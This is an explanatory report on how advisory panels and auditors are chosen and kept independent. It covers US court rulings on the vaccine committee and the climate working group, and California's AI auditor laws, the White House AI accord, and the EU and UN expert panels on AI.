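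The committee also wanted outside critics to come from broadly representative groups. This would have prevented the outcome from being settled in advance, but, as Moynihan had recognised, a balanced panel may bargain its way to the kind of hedged consensus that the exercise was supposed to challenge. Appointing two panels with opposite leanings would avoid this, since each could argue as hard as it liked. Bush could have added a second panel of ten people for another twelve weeks at little cost compared with the defence budgets at stake. The committee came close to this idea when it called for competing and alternative estimates.

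Closer supervision, another of its recommendations, would have kept Team B to its agreed task or made the board formally approve the change. It also proposed replacing individual intelligence officers with a group that would write estimates together. This might have improved the official work, but would not have affected the choice of critics. None of its published recommendations dealt directly with leaks or the mismatch in rank. The agencies could have fixed the mismatch themselves by sending Stoertz and other senior people to lead the debate.

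Team B made some sensible proposals too, which the CIA preserved with the minutes. It suggested that an outside adversarial team challenge the estimates from time to time, perhaps every second year at first, with different members each time. It also wanted every major estimate to include a review of how earlier ones had turned out, written by analysts who had not worked on them. The critics should be held to the same rule, giving numbers and dates, as Team B did for the Backfire, for somebody else to check.

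By 1986, Stoertz wrote, the agencies were consulting more outsiders from a wider range of opinion, but as advisers rather than competitors. This lowers the risk of a stacked panel, but it also gives up some of the force of an opponent who sincerely disagrees. Laboratory experiments suggest that sincere dissent has more force than an appointed devil's advocate.

An agency that wants a panel to argue against its official view should say openly that the panel is one-sided, publish the official reply alongside the panel's report, and make the final judgement itself. It may also have to comply with the US federal law requiring balanced advisory committees, which became an issue for the Energy Department's Climate Working Group in 2025.

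## Court rulings on one-sided panels

The main US law against one-sided advisory panels is the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972. In early 2026 two federal judges in Massachusetts applied it to two panels with members handpicked by cabinet secretaries. One judge declared that the Energy Department had broken the law with its climate change panel, and the other found that the health secretary probably had with a vaccine panel. The government had already used each panel's work by the time the court ruled.

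### What the 1972 law requires

Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act because advisory committees had multiplied and the public often could not see what they were doing. An agency that sets up a committee must give it a written charter, open its meetings to the public and make its records available. The membership must be "fairly balanced" in the points of view represented and the work the committee has to do. The agency must also prevent the appointing authority or any special interest from inappropriately influencing the committee's advice.

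The Act does not specify which points of view matter, how many seats each should get, or when an appointing authority's influence becomes inappropriate. Government-wide regulations fill part of the gap, according to the ruling on the vaccine committee (Murphy's *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, 2026). The regulations direct agencies to consider who might be affected by the advice, search widely for candidates, and appoint members with relevant qualifications to technical committees. They also required a written plan for achieving balance until December 2025, when the government dropped that requirement while the vaccine case was under way.

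Agencies have also avoided conflict-of-interest rules by classifying members as "representatives", who need not disclose their finances. In 2004 GAO found that some agencies had not checked experts for conflicts because they had appointed them as representatives of their field, which is not an interest group with a position to defend. In 2008 GAO told Congress that the practice seemed to be continuing, despite clearer guidance.

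Outsiders can enforce the Act only through the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside agency actions that are unlawful or that the agency has not properly explained. In 2020, in a case about the EPA's ban on grant holders, the federal appeals court in Boston confirmed that judges can enforce the balance requirement this way. It added that an agency can strike many different balances. A judge therefore asks whether a committee's balance is fair given its functions, not whether a better one was possible.

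### Why Kennedy replaced the vaccine committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices has advised the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on vaccines since 1964, and its advice carries unusual legal weight. Once the CDC's director adopts a recommendation, most private insurers must cover the vaccine at no cost to the patient, and several public health programmes also follow the committee's list.

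On 9 June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the committee. He wrote in the Wall Street Journal that it had persistent conflicts of interest and had become little more than a rubber stamp for vaccines. His department gave the further reason that without the dismissals the administration could not have appointed a majority of the members until 2028.

The conflicts Kennedy complained of had once been common. Genevieve Kanter and colleagues reported in the medical journal JAMA that August that the share of members declaring a conflict had fallen from about 43% in 2000 to 5% in 2024, roughly one member in a committee of 17. These figures include only the conflicts that members declared. But even if some had hidden their ties, a conflict rule would justify removing those members or keeping them out of certain votes, rather than dismissing everyone. The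 department's point about 2028 better explains the scale of the dismissals. Kennedy's decision removed the protection of staggered terms, which stop a new administration from taking over a committee at once.

Kennedy announced the first replacements two days later and appointed more in September and January. He also removed medical societies, which he called special interest groups, from the working groups that study the evidence and draft recommendations. In December the new committee voted 8–3 to stop recommending a hepatitis B shot at birth for every baby and to let parents decide when the mother has tested negative for the virus. It had already weakened the recommendation for COVID-19 vaccines and voted against flu vaccines that contain the preservative thimerosal.

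In January 2026 the CDC cut the number of vaccines it routinely recommends for children from 17 to 11 without consulting even the new committee. The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups, which were already suing over earlier changes, asked the court to suspend the new schedule and the committee's votes.

### How the judge tested the committee's balance

Judge Brian Murphy began with the committee's job of advising on the use of vaccines, then compared the members' backgrounds with the committee's charter, which Kennedy had signed. The charter calls for people who know about immunisation and public health, or who have expertise in using vaccines, researching them, or assessing their safety and effectiveness.

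The committee had 15 members by then. Murphy assumed that two were qualified, because Kennedy had appointed them after the medical groups filed their request. Of the other 13, he found no evidence that six had any expertise in vaccines, and he thought three more had some relevant experience but too little to count as experts, which left four. The six included a psychiatrist, an emergency doctor and a transplant surgeon. The three included Retsef Levi, a professor of operations management at MIT who had co-written two papers on vaccines, both in 2025, and Robert Malone, who had worked on early mRNA technology some thirty years before.

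Murphy accepted that many of the members were experts in other fields, but he objected that a committee made up largely of people from outside a subject cannot represent the range of opinion within it. The medical groups had also argued that most of the members shared Kennedy's hostility to vaccines and that he had influenced the committee improperly. Murphy did not rule on improper influence, because the lack of expertise was enough to decide the matter.

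The way Kennedy chose the members supported this conclusion. Recruitment normally took about two years. The committee's staff invited nominations from 30 medical and public health organisations, among others, and candidates supplied letters of recommendation and conflict-of-interest forms for a steering committee to review. Kennedy had been in office for less than four months when he named the first replacements, and his department had not published the usual call for nominations. Murphy treated the missing steps as evidence that nobody had tried to balance the committee, even if the steps were not binding.

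The ruling's weakness is that it relied on an absence of evidence. Catherine Stein, for example, had studied tuberculosis and other infectious diseases for more than twenty years and had published 115 papers. Murphy found nothing that connected her work to vaccines, but another judge might have read the charter more generously. Murphy acknowledged that the members might have relevant experience he had not seen. The government could have shown it to him, but it relied on the short biographies on the CDC's website. Even Jaffe (2026), a lawyer working with a group that supported Kennedy's changes, complained in *Dispatch from the Trenches of AAP v. Kennedy* that the government never explained why the appointees were qualified.

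### What the judge suspended

On 16 March 2026 Murphy temporarily suspended the 13 appointments, the new committee's votes and the January vaccine schedule. He decided only that the medical groups would probably win, and called it a close question whether they would suffer the kind of harm that justifies acting before a full trial.

Murphy's reasoning on the vaccine schedule was separate. The Congressional Research Service notes that no specific statute governs how the CDC draws up the schedule. Murphy inferred the committee's role from the laws on insurance, Medicaid and veterans' health care that refer to its recommendations, since those references would be pointless if the CDC could ignore the committee. The government's lawyer had argued that the health secretary's discretion was so wide that no court could review even a recommendation to get a shot that gives people measles.

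The medical groups wanted Murphy to forbid the committee to meet, while the government said he should suspend only as many members as he needed to restore balance. He thought the first option was too intrusive and the second would have him choose the committee by vetoing people. He instead suspended 13 of the 15 members, which, as he recognised, also stopped the committee from meeting.

### The government's appeal

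The government's appeal concerns only the appointments, not the suspension of the schedule or the votes. Woodward and Zorn (2026), in *Reply Brief for Federal Defendants-Appellants*, accept that courts can enforce the balance requirement but argue that Murphy enforced it incorrectly.

Their main argument is that appointing someone to a committee, unlike issuing a rule or a licence, is not legally an "agency action". A court could review a written policy on who may serve, or a later decision that relied on an unbalanced committee. If it could also review each appointment, they say, any interested group could challenge the membership of any of roughly a thousand federal committees. They want judges to do "record review, not résumé review", meaning that judges would check the agency's stated reasons but not assess the members' qualifications.

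The medical groups answer that an agency could then do through appointments what it could not do through a written order. This objection is strong because, by the government's own account, a secretary who announced a ban on scientists with industry funding could be sued the same day, while one who never appointed them could not be sued until a later decision relied on the committee's advice. A careful secretary would therefore exclude them without a written policy.

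The government has a better case on the remedy. Only a committee as a whole can be unbalanced, not a single appointment, yet Murphy suspended four people whose expertise he had not faulted. Woodward and Zorn also point out that the harm the medical groups described came from changed recommendations, which Murphy had suspended separately.

The appeals court heard the case on 6 October 2026. *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026) reports that Chief Judge David Barron said it was hard to know what harm the suspension of the appointees was meant to address. Georgetown Law's case tracker, *American Academy of Pediatrics et al. v. Kennedy et al*, showed no decision by late October.

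In the meantime the United States has had no working vaccine committee. The committee had cancelled two meetings by the time of the hearing, and the government says it lacks the quorum to issue recommendations on flu shots. Kennedy could appoint new members, but the medical groups' lawyer said in an interview after the ruling that the groups would challenge further appointments. Law360's *Trump Revives Push To Reduce Kids' Vaccine Schedule* reports that in August, without the committee, President Trump signed an executive order recommending fewer vaccines for most children. Even when a court stops an official from using a captured panel, it cannot make him consult a sound one before making recommendations.

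### The Climate Working Group

In 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright chose five critics of mainstream climate science to write a report on greenhouse gases. The White House had recently dismissed more than 400 scientists working on the next National Climate Assessment (Los Angeles Times, *Trump administration's climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules*, 2026). The five critics met in secret at least 18 times (Society of Environmental Journalists, *Trump DOE's Climate Skepticism Effort Violated Federal Law, Judge Rules*).

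Their report came out in July 2025. It claimed that greenhouse gases probably affect the climate less severely than many scientists believe, according to S&P Global's *Environmental groups challenge climate study used to justify endangerment finding repeal* (2025). The day the report came out, the EPA cited the group's work in proposing to repeal its "endangerment finding", the 2009 determination that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. That finding was the legal basis for federal limits on greenhouse gas emissions from vehicles.

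Wright said that he had not controlled the authors' conclusions and that he wanted a more open debate about climate science. His department invited public comments on the report. His defence has some merit and resembles Senator Moynihan's case for Team B, that known critics can expose weaknesses a consensus report hides. But in 1976 officials were also to receive the agencies' own estimate, whereas in 2025 the White House had just dismissed the people who would have written the official assessment. The EPA also used the report before other scientists could answer it.

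Within weeks, more than 85 climate scientists, coordinated by Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp, submitted a review of over 400 pages in which they accused the group of selecting evidence and misrepresenting research. The National Academies concluded in a September 2025 assessment that the evidence behind the 2009 finding had grown stronger. A public comment period can therefore produce a thorough rebuttal, but the critics had only about a month to answer a case that the five authors had several months to prepare.

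### What the climate ruling changed

The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued in August 2025. The government argued that the Act did not apply because it exempts meetings held only to "exchange facts or information". Judge William Young rejected this argument on 17 September (Bloomberg Law, *Climate Working Group Must Follow Advisory Law, Court Rules*, 2025), but he refused to grant an immediate injunction because he did not think the group's work had caused irreparable harm (Mealey's, *Mass. Federal Judge Rules ‘Secret’ Climate Change Resistance Group Subject To FACA*, 2025).

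By then the Energy Department had disbanded the group. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *Judge Rules Department Of Energy’s Climate Working Group Was Illegal* describes this as an attempt to avoid legal scrutiny, but it did not work. According to E&E News' *Judge orders DOE to release records on climate working group*, the Justice Department later stopped contesting the claim that the Energy Department had broken the transparency rules, and Young gave the Energy Department two weeks to hand over the group's records, including the members' electronic messages.

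Young entered his judgment on 30 January 2026. The department had not denied failing to hold open meetings or assemble a balance of viewpoints, so he wrote that the violations were "now established as a matter of law", as Friedman reported. The victory was clear, but the ruling is a poor precedent for judging balance because Young never had to decide what a balanced panel on climate change would look like.

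The remedy was modest, and the report stayed in circulation. According to the Climate Litigation Database, Young declared that the Act applied to the group and accepted that releasing its records had repaired the environmental groups' injury, which was a lack of information. He also dismissed the EPA from the case because he saw no persuasive evidence that anyone outside the Energy Department had violated the Act. Anyone who objected to the EPA's use of the report would have to challenge the EPA's own decision.

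The EPA completed the repeal in February 2026, two weeks after the judgment. It relied on the legal argument that the Clean Air Act does not let it regulate vehicle emissions for their effect on the global climate. The group's report had helped to justify the proposal, but it seems to have mattered much less to the final decision. It is hard to tell whether the lawsuit or the scientists' criticism caused the EPA to change its emphasis, since the agency also had a practical reason to prefer a legal argument. If the courts accept it, a later administration could not reverse the repeal just by citing better science.

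### Balance among the public, interests or specialists

Neither ruling settled what "balanced" means for a panel. It could mean that the panel reflects public opinion, includes the groups its advice affects, or reflects the views of specialists in the subject.

Murphy used two of these readings in the same ruling. In deciding that the medical groups could sue, he relied on earlier cases holding that the balance requirement gives people directly affected by a committee's work some representation on it. He judged the committee itself by whether its members represented opinion among vaccine experts. The two readings can coexist, since the Act mentions both points of view and functions, but they would often lead to different appointments.

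In an older case, from 1989, three appeals judges in Washington disagreed about a committee on bacteria in food that had scientists from industry, government and universities but no consumer advocates. One thought the committee was balanced because its work was technical. A second thought consumers needed a representative because they eat the food. The third thought the Act gave judges no usable standard and that they should stay out of such disputes. The committee's membership stood because the first and third judges would not overturn it.

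The table applies each reading to the two panels of 2025.

| What the panel should reflect | Vaccine committee | Climate panel | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion among the public | Some seats for people who distrust vaccines | Seats for the main political positions on climate change | Popular errors gain votes on factual questions |
| Interests the advice affects | Doctors, patients, insurers and manufacturers | Energy companies, motorists and people exposed to floods or heat | Members bargain for their own side |
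| Opinion among specialists | Vaccine researchers, with dissenters in rough proportion | Climate scientists, with critics in rough proportion | A dominant school of thought can exclude its rivals |

The best reading depends on what the panel is asked to decide. Whether a vaccine prevents hepatitis B is a question for specialists, because a parent's opinion does not change the answer. But the people affected have a good claim to be heard on whether every newborn should get it by default or only those whose parents ask, since that also involves cost, convenience and how much risk people will accept. The vaccine committee answers both kinds of question in a single vote. An agency could separate them by having specialists report on the facts and a broader group advise on the recommendation.

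Reserving seats for public opinion is hardest to defend on a scientific panel, because the public already has a say through the elected officials who receive the advice. If those officials also fill the panel with people who agree with them, they are likely to learn little from it.

### What judges can check

Judges have been most willing to enforce rules whose violations are easy to prove, such as a closed meeting, a missing notice or an undisclosed document. A judge can see that the department broke such a rule without forming an opinion on climate science. Members' expertise is harder to assess, but a judge can at least compare a member's biography with the panel's charter.

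The two cases needed different tests. A check of qualifications would probably have cleared most of the climate panel, whose members included scientists with long records of climate research, and a check for openness would have cleared the vaccine committee, which met and voted in public. Neither test would catch a panel of well-qualified people who all take one side of a dispute and meet in public. To find that panel unbalanced, a judge would have to work out how opinion divides among specialists and where each member stands. The ban on inappropriate influence by the appointing authority covers this situation more directly, but someone would have to prove what the appointing official intended.

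An agency can also weaken the standard that a court would apply. Murphy relied on the vaccine committee's charter and balance plan, both written by the government. A future secretary who wanted the same committee could first rewrite the charter so that any medical degree was enough to qualify.

Both rulings also came late. Nine months passed between the first new appointments to the vaccine committee and their suspension, and in that time the CDC adopted the results of three sets of votes. Six months passed between the climate report and the final judgment. A court can act earlier by barring an agency from relying on an unlawful committee's advice. Murphy cites a 2019 Montana case in which a judge did this, but he thought he did not need to do the same because he could suspend the votes themselves. Such an order would have suited the climate case better than a declaration, since the report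 had no legal force for a judge to suspend and was useful to the government because it could be cited.

Congress could reduce the delay by requiring agencies to publish a panel's proposed members and the reasons for choosing them, perhaps 60 days before the first meeting. Objectors could then go to court before the panel gave any advice, and the judge could review a written explanation instead of a web page of biographies. The rule would need an exception for emergencies such as a new epidemic, with a fixed expiry date so that an agency could not use a temporary panel indefinitely.

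## Independence rules for AI auditors and AI expert panels

The Federal Advisory Committee Act covers groups that advise US agencies. It does not apply to auditors that AI companies hire, or to scientific panels that the European Union or the United Nations sets up. These auditors and panels have their own independence rules, most of them written since 2024.

An AI auditor examines one company's systems or safety practices, while an expert panel reports what scientists know about AI in general. Neither yet certifies that an advanced AI system is safe. The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. Anyone who wanted a formal verdict on safety would probably recruit from existing auditors and panel members.

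### California's designated auditors

California's SB 813, which became law on 9 September 2026, lets the state give selected AI auditors the title of "independent verification organization". The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors apply for the title and what could make them lose it. Applicants must name the benchmarks and methods they intend to use and show that their staff are competent.

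The scheme is voluntary. A company can develop and sell AI in California without hiring one of these organisations or undergoing any audit. The agency must also publish a notice that its criteria are not a state endorsement of any AI system.

A designated organisation may take payment from the company it assesses, at reasonable market rates, as long as neither the payment nor its size depends on the result. The company must not control the organisation's management, operations or conclusions. The law lists these as criteria for the agency to consider when it chooses organisations, so their effect will depend on how strictly the agency applies them.

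The payment rule bars a bonus for a clean report but leaves the company free to change auditors. Suppose an audit brings in $2 million a year, and a critical report raises the chance of losing the client from 10% to 40%. The critical report then costs the auditor an expected $600,000 in next year's fees, even though the contract doesn't tie payment to the result. Factories in Gujarat got false pollution readings in much the same way, by choosing their own auditors.

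SB 813 also requires the agency to convene working groups that help it identify standards and write its criteria. The groups must include engineers from competing AI companies and experts on AI safety. This balance has some value, because an engineer from one company is likely to notice a standard that suits a rival. But all the companies gain from a lenient standard, and the large ones may gain from an expensive one that small competitors cannot afford to meet.

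The law does not set a voting rule or the number of seats for each side. The agency can consult consumer and labour groups, but the law does not guarantee them a seat. A working group with nine company engineers and one safety expert would comply with the law. The agency must report the working groups' findings to the legislature, so outsiders can at least criticise them.

After its first year, each designated organisation must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on any funding changes that affect its independence. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must explain why and keep the full version for five years. The agency's procedures for withdrawing a designation must take conflicts of interest into account.

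### How SB 813 lost its legal shield

Under the 2025 version of SB 813, California's attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models and applications. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for senators, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), explains that nobody could have recovered damages for an injury or lost property caused by a certified product unless the harm was intentional. In the committee's example, a company notices serious faults in its certified self-driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not have sued the company or the software's developer.

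A certificate worth that much gives companies a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier. The committee warned that competing certifiers might lower their standards to attract clients. The bill's checks on certifiers were also weak. A certifier would have audited its own independence from the industry, and the attorney general could have accepted or rejected its plan but not changed it.

Fathom, which sponsored the bill, hoped to become a certifier itself. It estimated that only a handful of organisations, including itself, had the necessary expertise. A coalition of technology-policy and children's groups doubted that anyone else in the country could qualify, and objected to handing a government function to private bodies under vague instructions. Fathom may have sincerely believed in the scheme, but it stood to benefit, and it had helped to shape both the market and the rules for entering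 it.

TechNet, which represents technology companies, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill, arguing that it would keep industry out of the certifying bodies, which would then lack the knowledge of people who build these systems. The final law partly addresses this objection by guaranteeing company engineers a place in the working groups.

The Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members represent injured people, pointed out that courts can already consider whether a company followed a sensible safety standard. The group argued that a company could cite a certifier's standards in its defence if they were good, but that injured people should not lose their case because of poor ones.

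The legal benefit then shrank. The bill's author first agreed to replace the full defence with a presumption that the developer had taken due care, which an injured person could overcome with evidence. In the final law, an audit that follows one of the identified standards is relevant to a lawsuit but does not decide it. That is close to what the Consumer Attorneys had asked for, and the smaller benefit reduces the reward for capturing an auditor.

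Late amendments, made on 24 August, also dropped a proposed state commission on AI safety and the minimum safety standards it would have developed. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, welcomed these changes but still opposed the bill. It thought that courts would give weight to "identified standards" although the text did not explain who identifies them or how, and that companies might buy audits simply to protect themselves from lawsuits.

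It also objected that applicants needed no minimum experience, accreditation or independent test of their methods. The association has a motive to find fault with outside audits, because it prefers that companies assess their own risks, but this objection is a good one. Vague entry requirements help a weak auditor obtain an official title, and customers may trust the title more than the notice that disclaims endorsement.

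Civil-society groups have a similar worry about audits in general. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could overlook the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public.

### California's register of AI auditors

A companion law, AB 1405, regulates auditors more directly. From 1 January 2029, anyone who sells or carries out a "covered" AI audit in California must first register with the Government Operations Agency. An audit is covered if it examines controls that a company needs in order to comply with state law. An audit that a company buys for other reasons, such as to keep a promise to the White House, may therefore fall outside the rules.

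Legislators changed the independence rules several times. An early draft only barred an auditor from taking a job with an audited company within 12 months of the audit. The table compares the March 2026 version, from AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* (2025), with the final law, from CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

| Situation | March 2026 version | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Joining the audited company afterwards | Banned for 12 months | Allowed, but nobody may seek, negotiate or accept a job there while working on the audit |
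| Auditing a former employer | Banned for 12 months after leaving | Banned for 12 months only if the person had a material role in the work under audit |
| Other interests | No financial interest apart from the audit fee | No financial, business, employment or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair independence; a reasonable fee is allowed |
| Checking one's own work | No specific rule | Banned |

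The final law is stricter about business relationships. A consulting firm that designed a company's safety controls can no longer audit them, and a large contract for other services could disqualify an auditor even if it owned no shares in the company. The final law also words the employment ban more clearly. The March version barred an "auditor" from accepting employment but defined an auditor as a person, partnership or corporation, so it was unclear whether the ban covered an audit firm's individual employees. The final rule refers to the individual doing the audit.

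It is weaker on auditors' later employment. An engineer can finish auditing a company, then apply for a job and start work there the same month. This gives her a reason to avoid upsetting a likely employer, even if she never mentions a job during the audit. The FDA's screening of its advisers has the same weakness.

A year-long ban could make it hard to recruit auditors in a field this small, because AI companies employ many of the people who understand their systems, and a good engineer might refuse audit work that ruled out job offers for a year. A compromise would be to apply the ban only to the senior auditors who sign the report, so that the junior staff who run the tests could still change jobs freely.

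Licensed accountants can meet the independence rules by following their own profession's standards. Every registered auditor must give the company a report that lists what the auditor did not examine and any important gaps in its access. AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish this report, so the public may see only what the company chooses to release. Auditors may not punish employees who report violations to the authorities, and members of the public can report misconduct through the agency's website. The agency can remove an auditor from the register after giving it a chance to correct the problem.

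### Compulsory audits and voluntary promises

Illinois went further than California in 2026 with an act that requires annual audits. A company that expects a bad result cannot avoid it by declining an audit, so it has more reason to look for a lenient auditor. A compulsory scheme therefore needs stronger rules on who chooses the auditor than a voluntary one does.

The federal government has relied on promises. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document that uses Trump's preferred name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

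1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the other three and receives their reports.

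The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) summarized its terms similarly in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

The accord uses the word "independent" but does not define it. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord also leaves open who may carry out an assessment and how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could therefore keep the promise by hiring an unconnected assessor to do a thorough examination, while another could keep it with a narrow check by a firm that had helped design the controls. Desai's description of the gap is accurate, although she runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments and would probably gain business from her proposed remedy, minimum qualifications for assessors.

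In December the White House published deadlines it had agreed with the six companies. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each company has promised to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for the safety controls are due a month later, along with a first meeting of the board committee if possible. The companies have not agreed on a deadline for the auditors to finish.

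Because of the order of these deadlines, an auditor hired in December may arrive before the company has settled the standards by which it will be judged. If the company asks the auditor for advice on those standards, the auditor will be assessing its own suggestions. California's AB 1405 would forbid that in a covered audit if the auditor's contribution was material, but the accord has no such rule.

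The companies have also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. Meeting is a sensible way to share technical knowledge, and the signers accept that governments may later turn the measures into law. But this arrangement lets the companies write the standards as well as choose the people who check them.

### Conditions that evaluators have proposed

Some evaluators have tried to define independence themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks every leading AI company to accept evaluators who work inside the company with access similar to that of its senior risk staff, and sets five conditions for embedding them. It is an open letter from more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

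The first condition concerns independence. An AI company should not own or govern the evaluator, the two should have no other significant business together, and no payment or reward should depend on the findings. The evaluator should control what it writes and disclose possible conflicts. California's payment rule covers payments that depend on the findings, but not the risk of losing future work. A separate condition in the letter addresses that risk by calling for protection against retaliation, including lawsuits, and for funding that evaluators can count on even after an unflattering report.

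Under the other conditions, companies should use several evaluators with different skills and let them explain where they disagree with one another or with company staff. Evaluators should be able to speak directly to the company's board and publish their findings with only limited, temporary redactions. They should also have access to the same relevant systems and data as the company's own senior assessors.

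The letter cites the AEF-1 standard as one set of terms of this kind. Early adopters include Transluce, SecureBio and METR, which all evaluate AI systems. Several signatories lead or work for such organisations, which would gain from a rule requiring every company to admit evaluators. But they have also proposed limits on their own income, since an evaluator that followed the letter could not build a large consulting business with the companies it examined.

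Anthropic has since published its own definition of independence. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it wrote that an evaluator should not own shares in the company it examines or depend on that company financially or operationally. Anthropic announced in the same October update that it had begun to give a METR team access like that of its employees, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. It also named SecureBio and Accenture, a consulting firm, as evaluators.

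The definitions might treat Accenture differently. In December 2025 it announced a business partnership with Anthropic that included training about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Anthropic's AI, Claude. A firm of Accenture's size is unlikely to depend financially on this partnership, so it would probably pass Anthropic's test. It might fail the Forum's stricter condition, which rules out other significant business. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad 2026) questions more generally whether Anthropic's approach will produce meaningful oversight.

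The industry as a whole has made more limited commitments. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of leading AI developers, recognises that outside assessments can add expertise and independence, but describes them as a complement to the companies' own assessments, for use "where appropriate". A company that decides when outside review is appropriate can skip it when it expects the most criticism.

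### How deeply an auditor looks

Independence is of little use if the auditor can't see enough information. In January 2026 researchers proposed a scale of four AI Assurance Levels to show how thorough an audit was. The lowest, AAL-1, is an audit of particular systems over a limited period. The highest, AAL-4, is continuous checking designed to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. All four levels rely on secure access to information that the company does not publish, because public documents leave out many details that affect safety.

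Publishing an audit's level on a scale like this would help customers judge roughly how much to rely on the result. A customer who reads only that a company "passed an independent audit" cannot tell whether the auditor spent two weeks reading policies or a year testing models. The level would still not reveal whether the company had shopped around for its auditor, so an audit report should state both the depth of the audit and how the company chose the auditor.

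Auditors also have to work with immature methods. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is hard to design a test that reliably measures what the assessor wants to know, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Some auditors are trying to keep up by testing more often. Desai describes a new service that combines a standard review of a company's controls with technical tests of its AI agents, repeated every quarter.

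Weak methods make capture harder to detect. In Gujarat, a second team could catch a false reading by measuring the same chimney. But if two AI evaluators disagree about whether a model would deceive its users, one of them may be biased, or they may have asked different questions. The Forum's proposal to use several evaluators and publish their disagreements is more useful here than a single audit, because it gives readers some idea of how much the result depends on the evaluator.

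### The EU's panel of 60

Expert panels on AI have a broader job than auditors, and different authorities appoint them. The EU's AI Act of 2024 created a scientific panel to advise on general-purpose AI models. The European Commission chooses its members, up to 60 of them, for renewable two-year terms.

Article 68 of the Act requires panel members to have up-to-date scientific or technical expertise, to be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, and to be able to work carefully and objectively. Members may not take instructions from anyone. Each must publicly declare their interests, and the Commission's AI Office must manage any conflicts that arise. The Commission must also ensure fair representation by gender and geography.

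The independence test is broad because many companies provide AI systems of some kind. Read strictly, it could exclude a professor who advises a small maker of hospital software as well as one who advises OpenAI. Indirect ties, such as a research grant to the professor's laboratory or free use of a company's computers, are harder to judge. If the Commission excluded everyone with such ties, it might lose much of the field, as the FDA has found with specialists in rare cancers. The rule also doesn't address industrial selection, which shapes the pool of experts long before the Commission chooses a panel.

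The panel has more influence over individual companies than most advisory bodies do. If it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the AI Office a formal alert. The Commission can then investigate and may appoint independent experts, including panel members, to evaluate the model. The Commission, not the company, chooses these experts, which avoids the main weakness of the American schemes.

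The Commission could still capture the panel. It chooses the members and decides what to do with their alerts, and it wants Europe to attract AI investment. It could appoint 60 well-qualified people who all think the risks are exaggerated if it wants to avoid confrontations, or 60 who all think the risks are underestimated if it wants stricter rules. Public declarations of interests would not reveal such a selection, because they cover members' finances and affiliations rather than their opinions.

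### The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity and produce a yearly summary of the evidence, which may inform policy but not prescribe it. The secretary-general openly called for candidates, considered governments' nominations and proposed a list to the Assembly. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, and the United States cast one of the two votes against it.

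No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, UN employees may not serve, and members must disclose conflicts of interest. These rules spread the seats among countries and employers but still allow people who work for AI companies to serve. In principle, the six companies that signed the White House accord could supply 12 of the 40 members, which is less than a third. Such members would bring knowledge that few academics have, but the panel would be safer if they stood aside when it discussed their employers' products.

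Governments also commissioned the International AI Safety Report after a summit in Britain in November 2023. The British government asked the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair it. A team of researchers writes the text, and an advisory panel comments on it. The panel's experts are nominated by about 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. More than 100 experts contributed to the second full edition, which came out in February 2026. The report summarises published research and does not recommend policies.

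The chair and the writers have the final say over the content, which protects the report from the line-by-line bargaining between governments that climate summaries go through. It also makes the choice of chair unusually important. Bengio, a highly respected scientist, has publicly warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic, so readers who think that danger is remote may suspect the report of favoring his view. The report includes descriptions of where experts disagree, which partly addresses this concern. An interim version in 2024 also included an objection from Ireland's representative on the advisory panel, who thought its language made the outlook seem too bleak.

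The report lists its contributors' affiliations, so readers can see who employs them but not who pays them consulting fees. AI companies and civil-society groups have commented on drafts, which lets the companies correct technical errors without controlling the text. Publishing the comments with the writers' replies would show whether company criticism had softened any conclusions.

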